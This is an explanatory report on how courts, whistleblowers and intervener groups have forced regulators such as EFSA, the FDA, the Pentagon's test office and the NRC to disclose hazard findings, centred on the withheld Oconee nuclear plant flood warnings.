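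The court ruled that it was irrelevant whether the data EFSA had released were sufficient. Once the emissions rule applied, commercial interests could not justify withholding any part of a study. The judges annulled EFSA's refusal to release the complete rabbit studies, except for names and signatures, and the disputed sections of the 12 cancer studies. But the European Commission had already renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017, so the ruling came too late for the applicants to use the full studies in that decision.

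### How later judgments have treated the rule

The rule is strongest for substances already in use. *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization* (Campbell and Burchi, 2018) describes how the General Court denied Greenpeace and Pesticide Action Network Europe access to documents about glyphosate's first approval, including the complete list of tests that companies had submitted. That decision came less than four months before the glyphosate judgments.

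In *Arysta Lifescience v EFSA* (2025), the General Court applied the rule to a pesticide's co-formulants, which are ingredients other than the active substance (and certain special additives), such as those that help a product spread over leaves. Three members of the European Parliament had asked for the list of co-formulants in Captan 80 WG, a fungicide. This time EFSA decided to release the list, and the manufacturer sued to block the release. The company argued that it had submitted the list only to illustrate a possible use of the active substance, captan, during the renewal of captan's approval. The court held that the list concerned actual emissions because the product was already on sale with the same ingredients. EFSA had not assessed the company's commercial losses, and the court said it didn't need to.

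A case note on the judgment, *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority*, points out that some co-formulants have proved more toxic than the active substance. It also warns that the law remains uncertain for substances not yet on the market. This gap is serious because disclosure before a first approval could help outsiders find a mistake before anyone is exposed.

The emissions rule is also much weaker against exceptions that don't concern commercial secrets. In the General Court's *ClientEarth AISBL v European Commission* (2026), the environmental group had asked for member states' positions on two pesticides, mancozeb and cypermethrin. According to ClientEarth, EFSA had identified a high risk to aquatic organisms from cypermethrin. The Commission withheld most of the documents to protect its decision-making and some to protect court proceedings. More than five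 years after the request, the judges rejected the Commission's claim about decision-making but accepted the one about court proceedings. For that exception, the 2006 regulation only requires institutions to interpret their grounds for refusal narrowly. ClientEarth had to show precisely why these documents should be disclosed despite the exception, and the court found its general arguments about health and the environment insufficient.

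Outside environmental law the rule does nothing. The EU's AI Act, for example, has confidentiality rules of its own.

### The FDA's refusal letters

An agency can also publish hazard findings without a court order. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began publishing its complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it won't approve a new drug application in its present form. It had typically withheld the letters, citing confidentiality, unless it later approved the drug and published them with the other approval papers.

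That left companies to describe their own rejections. HealthDay's *FDA publishes full texts of response letters to drug applications* cites a 2015 FDA study that found companies' public announcements omitted 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. Companies also failed to disclose 40 per cent of the FDA's calls for further clinical trials. Investors, doctors and patients could easily misjudge a drug, and another developer could repeat the rejected company's mistake.

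The first release, on 10 July 2025, changed little: it put more than 200 letters into one database, but all of them concerned drugs that the FDA later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). On 4 September, the agency published 89 letters, issued since 2024, about pending or withdrawn applications. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) called this a significant change of policy because the public had never before had access to letters about pending or unapproved products. The FDA also promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. It would release letters about withdrawn or abandoned applications in batches, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters*.

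The FDA still redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal information from the letters it releases, but leaves in the companies' names. Lawyers at Sidley had expected steep legal obstacles to releasing letters about unapproved drugs, and companies may still dispute what the agency chooses to redact. Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* noted that the firm knew of no company that the FDA had asked to check the redactions. The agency evidently thinks it can remove the secrets and leave the safety findings readable, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier practice of withholding whole letters. The new practice is based on the agency's own policy, so a future commissioner could end it more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

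### The Pentagon's weapons-testing reports

Even a statutory duty to publish may not keep findings public. The US Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons are effective and safe for the troops who use them. The law requires it to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress. Defense News reported that in 2026 the office removed all its public reports from open access, including material that had been public for years. Readers now need an access card issued by the department.

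An official said that foreign adversaries could use artificial intelligence tools to build detailed profiles of American military vulnerabilities from the reports. This concern has some merit, since many separately harmless findings can reveal a pattern. But it is a stronger reason to edit future reports than to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. The office was also losing much of its capacity to find defects. Its staff fell by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent after a May 2025 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Critics saw the removal of the reports as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight.

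The office can still report to Congress under the card requirement, but voters, journalists and outside engineers are shut out and can no longer compare the testers' findings with what lawmakers fund. Anyone can still request a report under FOIA, but appeals courts disagree about whether a judge can order an agency to post records online or only to give them to the person who sued. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation by 26 August.

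## What happened when flood warnings about the Oconee nuclear plant were withheld?

When the NRC withheld its flood warnings about the Oconee nuclear plant, people living nearby had no public-interest override they could use to obtain them. From 2007 the agency marked its correspondence about the flood danger as security-related. It released the main letters in early 2013, after FOIA requests and complaints from two of its own engineers. Duke Energy completed the flood protection in 2016, more than four years after the NRC's original deadline. The requests and complaints clearly helped get the records published, but it is much harder to show that publicity got the protection built sooner.

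### A wall too low for the flood

Oconee took its backup power from the nearby Keowee hydroelectric dam. According to Lochbaum, it was the only American nuclear plant that did not rely on emergency diesel generators. A separate building, the Standby Shutdown Facility, housed last-resort cooling equipment that could keep all three reactors safely shut down for about three days after a loss of normal power. A failure of the Jocassee Dam upstream could disable both the backup power and this building. Duke's 1992 flood study assumed that the water would breach the Keowee Dam too.

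In the 1980s Duke calculated that the flood would be only 4.71 feet deep at the plant, and it built a 5-foot wall around the building's entrance. The 1992 study estimated a flood more than twice the height of the wall. According to the NRC's *Oconee Flood Protection*, an internal staff briefing, Duke that same year removed from the plant's licensing basis both the wall and the dam failure. The licensing basis is the set of requirements and commitments against which the NRC judges a plant. Staff later called Duke's argument for the removal "potentially inappropriate". They could no longer obtain the 1980s study, so they had only the 1992 study, which showed that the wall was too low.

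The NRC returned to the problem by accident. In August 2003 workers opened a hole in the flood barrier to run a temporary power cable, and nobody closed it for almost two years. An inspector cited Duke for poor work practices, and Duke contested the citation. Criscione writes that the inspector, while defending the citation, found papers showing that the barrier would have been too low even without the hole.

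During Duke's second appeal, NRC staff found that the company had also underestimated how often such dams fail. Cunningham, Hiland and Gitter explain the error in *Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard*, a draft memo from around the end of 2008. Duke had left failures of earthen dams out of its count but included the years those dams had operated, which made the failure rate look lower than it was.

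Later accounts disagree about some basic measurements. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader* (2017) puts the dam about 21 miles from the plant and the wall's height at about seven feet. Criscione's 2012 email to the NRC's chairman gives the distance as 11 miles, and World Nuclear News' *Oconee flood protection improvements complete* gives 12. The 21 is almost certainly a mistake, since Lochbaum had written 12 miles in 2012. The NRC's slides for a November 2008 meeting with Duke, *Oconee Site Flood Protection* (2008), confirm that the building was protected only up to five feet. According to the NRC's *Justification for Continued Operation of Oconee Nuclear*, Duke had proposed raising the entrance walls to 7.5 feet, which may explain Lochbaum's figure of seven. A wall of either height would have been far too low for a flood of 12.5 to 16.8 feet.

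### The chance of a meltdown

Cunningham and colleagues used a national database of dam failures to estimate how often a dam like Jocassee fails. The database contained four failures of rockfill dams more than 50 feet high in 19,900 dam-years (a dam-year is one dam operating for one year). After a statistical adjustment for the small number of failures, they estimated the yearly chance of failure at about 2.1 in 10,000, with a plausible range of 1 to 3.7 in 10,000. Their conclusions put it on the order of 1 in 10,000. Criscione (2012), in *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station Could Lead to Fukushima*, used 2.8 in 10,000, the figure that critics of the NRC usually quote.

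If the dam failed, the water would cut off the plant's power, flow over the wall and submerge the backup building, leaving the operators with no working means of cooling the reactors. Lochbaum reports that the NRC put the chance of all three reactors melting down in that case at 100 per cent. They could melt within about 10 hours, and the containment buildings could fail within 60.

Before the repairs, then, a meltdown from this cause was about as likely as the dam failing. For a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Oconee's licences would have expired in 2033 and 2034, but the plant received a second renewal in 2025, according to POWER's *Duke Energy’s Robinson Nuclear Plant Gets NRC Approval to Operate Until 2050* (2026). The renewal adds twenty years, so the licences that would have expired in 2033 now run to 2053.

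| Yearly chance of dam failure | 2006–2016 (10 years) | 2012 to the old expiry date (about 20 years) | 2026–2053 (27 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 370 |
| 2.1 in 10,000 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 235 | 1 in 174 |
| 2.8 in 10,000 | 1 in 358 | 1 in 179 | 1 in 133 |

The 2006–2016 column covers the years from when the problem was rediscovered to when the NRC approved the repairs, so it roughly shows the meltdown risk to people near the plant while the agency and Duke dealt with the problem. The last column gives only the chance that the dam fails. The chance of a meltdown should now be much lower if the new flood protection works as the NRC expects.

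All these figures treat Jocassee as an average dam of its type. It may be better than average, since Duke watched it by camera and inspected it every two weeks, but an average based on four failures can't show whether it is.

Some of the critics' comparisons with Fukushima, where a tsunami caused three meltdowns in March 2011, are less reliable. An anonymous NRC engineer said in HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* (2012) that a catastrophic failure of Jocassee was hundreds of times more likely than the 51-foot wave at Fukushima. But Lochbaum cited a yearly chance of around 1 in 1,000 for a wave higher than Fukushima's seawall, which would make the wave more likely than the dam failure. The engineer also called containment failure an absolute certainty. But Criscione put the yearly risk at Oconee on the order of 1 in 10,000 for core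 damage and 1 in 100,000 for core damage followed by containment failure. His figures suggest that most meltdowns would not lead to a large release of radiation.

### The deadline that slipped

Duke answered the NRC's August 2008 letter in September. At the November meeting, NRC staff told the company that its answer was insufficient. Duke had argued that dam failures were not part of its licensing basis, and had dismissed ways the dam could fail that the staff considered credible.

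The staff nevertheless let the plant keep running. Cunningham and colleagues reasoned that the dam was unlikely to fail in the next two years and that an accident would develop over days, leaving time for an emergency response. Drought had also lowered the lake to about 23 feet below full, reducing the load on the dam. In the same passage they wrote that the plant's present configuration "does not afford adequate protection". Adequate protection is the standard the Atomic Energy Act sets for nuclear plants, so the plant's neighbours would probably have wanted to read that sentence most.

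On 22 June 2010 the NRC sent Duke a confirmatory action letter, which records what a company has agreed to do. According to Criscione, the letter required Duke to have adequate flood protection by 30 November 2011. In January 2011 Mitman, then still at the NRC, filed a formal dissent because he thought Duke's flood analyses were too optimistic. On a call in February, Duke agreed to add a fair-weather failure of the dam to its licensing basis, but said the permanent modifications would be the biggest obstacle to meeting the November deadline (NRC's *Summary of February 9, 2011, Teleconference with Duke Energy* (2011)).

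Duke's repair deadline moved back after the Fukushima disaster. Seven weeks after the tsunami, Duke sent the NRC its list of planned defences and a new schedule. Duke would now finish 30 months after the NRC and FERC, the dam's regulator, approved its plans. The NRC then merged the problem with its wider post-Fukushima programme, and the expected completion date slipped to 2017. On 20 September 2012 the agency insisted that Duke finish by the end of 2016. Duke thus had about five extra years, and outsiders could not see the original deadline during that time.

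### The redacted study and the two letters

In July 2011, Richard Perkins and his colleagues completed their study of dam failures upstream of nuclear plants. They concluded that the resulting floods posed "a larger than expected risk to plants and public safety" and named Oconee and other plants, including Fort Calhoun in Nebraska and Watts Bar in Tennessee.

In February 2012 the NRC decided to remove from the public version anything that had come from a document marked "Official Use Only". The rule applied whether or not the information was dangerous, so staff could delete a harmless number because it came from a letter with that marking. The agency published the redacted study on 6 March and announced that it "did not identify any immediate safety concerns".

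Perkins wrote to the NRC's Inspector General on 14 September 2012. He alleged that staff had falsely cited security and might be trying to avoid embarrassment, because the deleted passages showed that the NRC had long known of the danger and had failed to act properly. He was well placed to judge the deletions from his own report, but he was guessing at his colleagues' motives.

Four days later Lawrence Criscione emailed a 19-page letter to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and copied it to congressional staff. He did not work on Oconee, and admitted that he knew about the matter only from documents and might have missed some. He asked the agency's lawyers and security specialists to review whether the NRC could publish the records, and asked the Inspector General to investigate whether staff were misusing the security marking.

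### The NRC's reasons and the engineers' answer

The NRC mainly argued that an attacker could use the details. In December 2014 NRC officials wrote that releasing a diagram of the dam could endanger the people living below it. This argument applies regardless of why the engineers studied the flood, because a saboteur could use a timeline drawn up for an earthquake to see how much harm destroying the dam would do. The courts had already accepted that reasoning for maps of dam-break floods.

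The NRC also considered the plant safe enough to run in the meantime. Duke had taken interim measures, such as constant monitoring of the dam, and had promised to update its instructions for severe accidents. If these had made the danger negligible, the public would have had less need for a warning. But monitoring did not raise the flood wall, and any protection from drought was temporary.

Criscione answered that safety and security are different problems. The Oconee documents dealt only with natural events and faults in design or construction, and the remedy for those was stronger flood protection. In *Does NRC Correspondence Speak to Failure Modes of the Jocassee Dam?*, Mitman (2009) likewise described Duke's analysis as concerned with piping, in which water erodes a dam from inside. Criscione argued that if someone might attack the dam, the government should guard it and could keep the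 details secret. He thought the NRC should have dealt with any real security weakness within months of rediscovering the problem in 2006.

This objection is strong against six years of secrecy but weaker against a short delay, because guards take time to arrange and publishing a weakness before anyone has dealt with it can add to the danger. The NRC acknowledged in its own guidance that secrecy might only hinder an attacker and that improving security was sometimes better. Criscione had found no sign that the agency had studied the threat to Jocassee in detail. He proposed that the NRC be required to carry out a formal security assessment whenever it withheld an important safety concern on staff judgement alone, which would at least have given it an occasion to end the secrecy.

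Other agencies apparently saw less need to withhold the information. The NRC's spokesman said it had coordinated the "necessary redactions" with FERC, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Department of Homeland Security. PEER, the whistleblower support group that sued the NRC, maintained in *Lawsuit to Ventilate Reactor Inundation Nightmare Scenarios* that all three had consented to release. Both statements could be true, since the NRC could have consulted the other agencies and still redacted more than they asked.

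### Testing the redactions

The NRC justified its redactions on several grounds, including commercial confidentiality and danger to life. Only danger to life is a serious argument for withholding flood information, and it applies to some of the redactions much better than to others.

Security was not a good reason to withhold the yearly chance that the dam would fail, because an attacker has no use for the odds of an earthquake or a construction fault destroying it, whereas a resident needs them to judge the risk. The distance between the dam and the plant could help an attacker, but anyone could measure it on a map. The NRC conceded both points in practice in November 2024, when its staff redacted Criscione's email again but left the failure rate of 2.8 in 10,000 and the distance of 11 miles legible.

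The height of the flood is more sensitive because it confirms that destroying the dam would overwhelm the plant's defences. But the NRC had already published a comparison of that height with the wall in its April 2006 inspection report, so withholding the comparison later mainly kept it from people who did not know where to find it.

The best case for redaction in the 2011 study concerned Duke's timeline of when the reactors would melt down and the containment buildings would fail, which would tell an attacker how long the operators had to respond. Criscione pointed out that the timeline closely matched what had happened at Fukushima, so an attacker could guess most of it. A guess is still less useful than the owner's calculation, and it would have been reasonable to withhold the exact hours for a limited time. But local emergency planners needed those hours, and there was no good reason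 to hide that a dam failure would lead to meltdowns.

The passages showing how long the NRC had known about the problem should have been the easiest to release. FOIA does not let an agency withhold information because it is embarrassing, and knowing when the NRC learned that the flood wall was too low would not help anyone attack the wall. Criscione complained that the redactions removed what critics would need to assess the agency while leaving in what a terrorist would need to choose a target.

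The NRC's strongest case for withholding is the dam diagram, which was not part of the study. Construction details could plausibly help someone plan an attack, and residents can understand the flood danger without them. The agency's refusal letter did not explain which features of the diagram were dangerous, but it could hardly have done so in public.

### Appeals, a lawsuit and a settlement

In early 2013 the NRC released more than a hundred Oconee records that Jim Riccio of Greenpeace had requested. The index, NRC's *FOIA/PA-2012-0325* (2013), lists an internal paper from October 2008 titled "Why did the Oconee Flood issue Take Many Years to Address?" A separate release in February, NRC's *FOIA/PA-2013-0008* (2013), included the August 2008 letter and the confirmatory action letter.

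FOIA appeals achieved less. Criscione obtained part of one attachment in April 2013 but nothing in December 2014, when he sought the diagram. Requesters filed several other appeals only because the NRC had not answered in time, and the agency closed them once it replied.

PEER sued in the federal district court in Washington in 2013, objecting that the NRC was using Exemption 7(F), which covers law enforcement records, to hide engineering studies. The two sides settled. The NRC closed a FOIA appeal concerning Criscione's letter to Macfarlane and the accompanying email, and published both with only his home address and mobile number removed. Because of the settlement, *PEER v. NRC* did not establish whether the exemption covers a regulator's study of a natural flood.

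In 2015, the NRC released more records in response to a request for one employee's correspondence about the dam, with 392 pages in full and 284 redacted, according to its *Web Package for FOIA/PA Case 2014-0348* (2015). By December 2017, it had released nine of the most disputed records in full, it told Lochbaum in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2017). These included the 2008 letter, the confirmatory action letter, Melanie Galloway's 2009 dissent and the Duke letter containing the meltdown timeline. The agency said its experts had reviewed the records several times because so many people had requested them.

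The NRC eventually published in full documents it had called dangerous, which makes its original judgement hard to defend. But Lochbaum's conclusion that the agency had lacked legal grounds to keep hiding the information is too strong, because no court ruled on the question and the NRC described some of its later releases as discretionary.

### The inquiry into Criscione

Criscione had asked the Inspector General to investigate the NRC's use of security markings. According to Lochbaum, the Inspector General's office instead investigated Criscione for releasing information improperly. It told him he could resign, or it would refer his case to the Department of Justice for prosecution. He refused, and the office referred the case, but the department declined to prosecute. Lochbaum's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained the department's reply under FOIA, and the only reason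 marked on the form was "No Federal Offense Committed".

Lochbaum openly supported Criscione, but the form is good evidence that prosecutors saw no crime. The inquiry still cost Criscione money and caused him considerable stress, and other employees could see what happened to him after he sent marked documents to Congress.

He then took his concerns to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which reported to the White House and Congress in 2017. According to its announcement, *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC investigated itself and concluded that it had acted properly, that Oconee's barrier was adequate, and that all 19 plants were putting measures in place to limit the effects of floods. The summary line at the top of the announcement gives nearly the opposite impression, that the NRC had found that 19 plants failed to protect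 against flooding.

Criscione and other specialists were not persuaded. The acting special counsel, Tristan Leavitt, encouraged the NRC to consider their comments carefully, especially those on the height of Oconee's flood barrier. He did not order another investigation or commission an engineering study, so the disagreement over the barrier remained.

### Did publicity speed up the repair?

On 25 March 2013 Duke presented its plans to NRC engineers. The plans included moving a backup transmission line and protecting the embankments around the site, according to ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit*. On 17 June 2016 the NRC announced that the completed modifications would protect the reactors if the dam failed. Mitman disputes that Duke built everything the agency had required in 2011.

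NRC records suggest that the agency decided on a 2016 deadline before the whistleblowers wrote, although it insisted on that deadline six days after Perkins's letter and two days after Criscione's. NRC officials were circulating a draft reply to Duke on 6 August 2012, and a paper on options for revising the deadlines on 21 August, weeks before either engineer wrote. Criscione's email of 18 September already gave 2016 as the new deadline, before the NRC sent its letter.

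The March 2013 meeting came soon after the first large releases of documents, but the NRC's response to Fukushima could also explain it. The NRC had ordered all plants to reassess their flood risks after the disaster, and its correspondence shows that Duke submitted Oconee's reassessment on 12 March 2013. Publicity may have made it harder for the NRC to grant another extension, but the records don't prove this, and they give no sign that Duke finished earlier than it otherwise would have.

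It is equally hard to prove that secrecy caused the delay. But secrecy did prevent residents and local officials from objecting when Duke missed the 2011 deadline, which was when outside pressure might have been most useful.

### Records withdrawn again

In April 2024 the environmental groups Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club challenged Oconee's second licence renewal, relying on an updated report by Mitman. NRC staff removed the report from the public record and later posted a redacted version, according to the groups' lawyer, Curran (2025), in *Notice of Appeal of LBP-25-01*. On 17 January 2025 an NRC licensing board refused to hear the groups' objections, and the groups appealed to the Commission the next month.

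The staff also wanted a protective order limiting what the groups could do with sensitive information. The groups replied in their *Response by Beyond Nuclear and Sierra Club to Joint Motion* (2024) that they had obtained the information lawfully from public sources, and that the staff could not yet say exactly what was secret. Their main example was a 2011 safety evaluation of the flood risk, which the NRC had released in full in 2015 and had since withdrawn.

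The legal basis for withholding had also changed. The NRC now consults FERC about Critical Electric Infrastructure Information. Once FERC designates a passage, the NRC must withhold it under Exemption 3, as the NRC explained to another requester in its June 2025 *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The NRC therefore no longer has to argue that release would endanger anyone. If PEER's account is right, FERC had earlier consented to the release of much the same kind of information.

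The new redactions are inconsistent. In January 2025 staff blacked out the flood heights and the times to meltdown in the memo by Cunningham and colleagues. But the staff briefing on Oconee's flood protection, which gives a flood height of between 12 and 16 feet, is on the NRC's website, and the times to meltdown, 10 and 60 hours, have been on the Union of Concerned Scientists' website since 2012.

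## How have intervener groups forced regulators to disclose hazards?

Intervener groups have obtained the most information from regulators when they were parties to a licensing hearing and people inside the agency already doubted the official position. The clearest case dates from 1972, when a coalition of environmental groups obtained memos in which staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) questioned the emergency cooling of American reactors. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The groups did not stop the AEC from licensing the plants they were worried about. Groups that had only a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, or that faced a claim of national security, have obtained much less.

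### What an intervener can do

An intervener is a party to the agency's proceeding, unlike a FOIA requester, who can obtain records but has no say in what the agency decides. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding. The intervener raises contentions, which are specific objections to the licence. It can seek documents from the company and the agency's staff, and challenge their witnesses. If it loses, it can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal appeals court.

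The NRC has a lot of freedom to limit these rights. Thomas (2011) explained in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the Act does not say what a hearing must contain and that courts generally defer to the NRC's procedural rules. In the early 1970s interveners could cross-examine witnesses at length, but in most NRC hearings today the judges ask the questions.

Intervening is also hard work. In the spring of 1971 Dan Ford, a young economist at Harvard, noticed that the AEC had given the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had reported it. He persuaded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), then a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to intervene, and the group filed its petition hours before the deadline. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear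 Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon after these events, notes that the AEC required any intervener to participate as a full party in proceedings that sometimes lasted months.

The greater obstacle is that a contention must be specific. The NRC expects a group to identify what is wrong with an application and to support the objection with facts or expert opinion. If the agency is withholding the record that contains those facts, the group has to describe an error in an analysis it hasn't read, and the staff can call its objection speculative. The group can ask for the record first, but the agency whose work it wants to challenge has a large say in whether the group needs to see it.

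### The hearings on emergency cooling

UCS overcame this problem because the first evidence was unclassified and some of the people who had produced it were willing to talk. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the chain reaction stops but the fuel keeps producing heat. The emergency core-cooling system then has about a minute to cover the core with water again before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and rupture. In late 1970, researchers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested this on a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. Computer programs had predicted the result wrongly, and the AEC was relying on such programs to judge real reactors. The test did not show that full-size systems would fail, because the model was not realistic.

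The AEC issued interim standards for cooling systems in June 1971, and every reactor already operating or awaiting a licence could meet them. UCS opposed the standards at Pilgrim. Ford also questioned witnesses at the hearing on Indian Point 2, near New York City. The board at that hearing told the AEC in December that it had serious doubts about the standards. To avoid the same fight over every reactor, the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972.

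The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused to let the interveners subpoena documents or people, although parties to hearings on individual reactors had always had that right. But when the interveners threatened to sue under FOIA, the AEC overruled its own hearing board and released most of the other documents they wanted, mainly staff memos. It still withheld the formal review of the standards by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

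One of the memos was dated 1 June 1971, four weeks before the standards came out. In it Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who worked on reactor standards at the AEC, told the task force drafting the rules that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to provide "a clear basis for licensing".

The interveners' lawyer, Myron Cherry, now knew what to ask. He asked any task force member who could not personally support the official testimony to identify himself, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. Lauben said that if one variable in the computer programs were 20 per cent lower, a cooling system that met the standards might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that 20 per cent was within measurement uncertainty. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben's conclusion but admitted that Lauben understood that area better than he did. P.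 L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, testified that many colleagues shared his doubts, and when someone asked him to prove it, he read out 28 names.

Other papers reached the interveners by mail in unmarked envelopes. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that the AEC's reactor development division had made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for emergency cooling. He believed the division wanted to avoid spending time on the public's questions. Haire later lost his position and got another job, and officials denied that this was a reprisal. Rosen had already lost his position in January 1972 and become an adviser.

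The interveners achieved much more disclosure than regulatory change. In autumn 1972, before the hearing ended, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and license seventeen new plants. The final standards of December 1973 were only slightly stricter than the interim ones. The regulatory staff thought some reactors might have to run at up to 20 per cent below full power until their owners improved the cooling systems, though others doubted it. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who did most of UCS's technical analysis, called the changes largely cosmetic. The chapter is plainly on UCS's side, but its most damaging evidence comes from AEC employees speaking on the record.

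### The accident study that stayed in a drawer

The same lawyer later obtained a study that the AEC had kept unpublished for eight years. The study was an update of WASH-740, a 1957 report in which scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the effects of a reactor accident under very unfavourable conditions. Their worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the NRC. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the update in 1964.

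The update estimated worse consequences simply because reactors had become larger. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the AEC tried to soften the result by adding probabilities. One contractor had very little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two major accidents a year. A second estimate put the yearly chance for one reactor between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. Regulatory staff thought both estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the study.

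The update was unclassified and its existence was publicly known, but the AEC refused to give it to antinuclear groups. It then refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, promising him a new study instead. In 1973 Cherry threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release the update. Its worst-case estimate was perhaps 45,000 deaths, about thirteen times the 1957 figure.

By then the AEC had recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, to estimate both the probability and the consequences of accidents, and at the end of May 1973 the commissioners approved the full study. In September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that the older worst-case calculations were "far from reality". The objection had merit, since people can learn little about their risk from an estimate of deaths without a probability. But the commissioners had approved the study expecting it to confirm that a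 meltdown was about a one-in-a-million event. The draft of August 1974 put the figure at 1 in 17,000, almost sixty times higher, and found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures the AEC had concentrated on. The threatened lawsuit was one of several pressures that led to the new study, including questions from other federal agencies and a court defeat over environmental reviews. Still, having to release the old estimate made the AEC's leaders keener to produce a better one.

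### Hanauer's memo on containments

During the cooling hearings, Hanauer raised a different concern inside the AEC. A containment is the building meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. In a pressure-suppression containment, steam from a broken pipe condenses as it passes through water or ice, so the building can be smaller and weaker than a "dry" containment, which must withstand the full pressure. If steam leaks past the water or ice, the pressure may rise too high. In a 20 September memo, *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) judged that the design's safety disadvantages outweighed its advantages. He recommended that the AEC discourage the design and, after a date to be decided, stop accepting it in new construction permit applications.

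Joseph Hendrie, another member of the regulatory staff, replied five days later in *Note to John F. O'Leary* (Hendrie, 1972). He found the idea attractive in some ways. But the whole nuclear field had accepted the design, and he wrote that reversing the policy then "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would also cast doubt on plants that already had licences.

It is not clear when the public learned of this exchange. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) wrote on its blog that it had obtained the memos through a FOIA request and released them in October 1972. That date is hard to believe, because the release would have come during the cooling hearings, where Hanauer was a leading AEC witness, yet the surviving official correspondence is about a controversy in 1978. A senator asked for a hearing on the memos that year, and an NRC record of a constituent's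 letter dated 18 October 1978 concerns UCS reports that Hendrie had tried to suppress safety information. UCS may have written 1972 when it meant 1978.

Hendrie, by then a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioner, released other internal papers of his own in 1978 at Senator Gary Hart's suggestion. The agency also answered Hanauer's concerns in its *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*, which acknowledged that members of Congress and the public had recently taken them up. In April 1979, a month after the Three Mile Island accident, UCS's lawyers filed a *Freedom of Information Act Request* for papers in Hanauer's "Nugget File". Less than two months later, the NRC put the papers UCS lacked in its public reading room.

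In a letter to Hart in August 1980, Hendrie complained that UCS had put the worst possible interpretation on his writings. He said he had written the notes for colleagues who knew the background, and that they were often cryptic and sometimes joking or bad-tempered. That is a reasonable warning about reading old office notes, but it does little to explain away Hanauer's memo, which made a plain recommendation and gave a reason. If the memo did stay private until 1978, the public did not know about it during the years when a ban on new designs would have been easiest. By UCS's count, 44 operating American reactors had containments of this general type at the time of the Fukushima accident.

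### Closed hearings and the Mothers for Peace

A protective order is a compromise between publishing a sensitive record and hiding it from everyone outside the agency. An intervener's lawyers and experts may read the record if they promise to keep it secret, and the board can hear arguments about it in a closed session. Residents still can't read the record, but experts on their side can, and can then say exactly what is wrong with the analysis. The arrangement can also hurt a group that already has the information, because the group may have to stop talking about it. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club faced that prospect at Oconee in 2024.

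San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group in California, tried to get such a hearing and failed. It challenged the NRC's approval of a storage site for spent nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but the NRC had refused on principle to consider a terrorist attack. At first the group won. In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006) that the agency could not exclude the subject altogether. The court said that security might justify changing the procedure, but that the NRC still had to let the public contribute information.

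The NRC staff then studied attacks and concluded in August 2007 that the storage site would have no significant effect on the environment. They estimated that even in the most severe plausible attack, the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem. They did not publish the attack scenarios or how much radioactive material they had assumed would escape.

The group's main objection shows the circular problem. Its members thought an attacker could set fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding and contaminate a wide area. They couldn't see whether the staff had considered such a fire, so they inferred from the low doses that it had not. The NRC refused to admit the objection, partly because a hearing on it would require substantial disclosure of classified and security information. It also refused the group's request for a closed hearing, saying that the risk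 of sharing the information outweighed any benefit "even under protective order".

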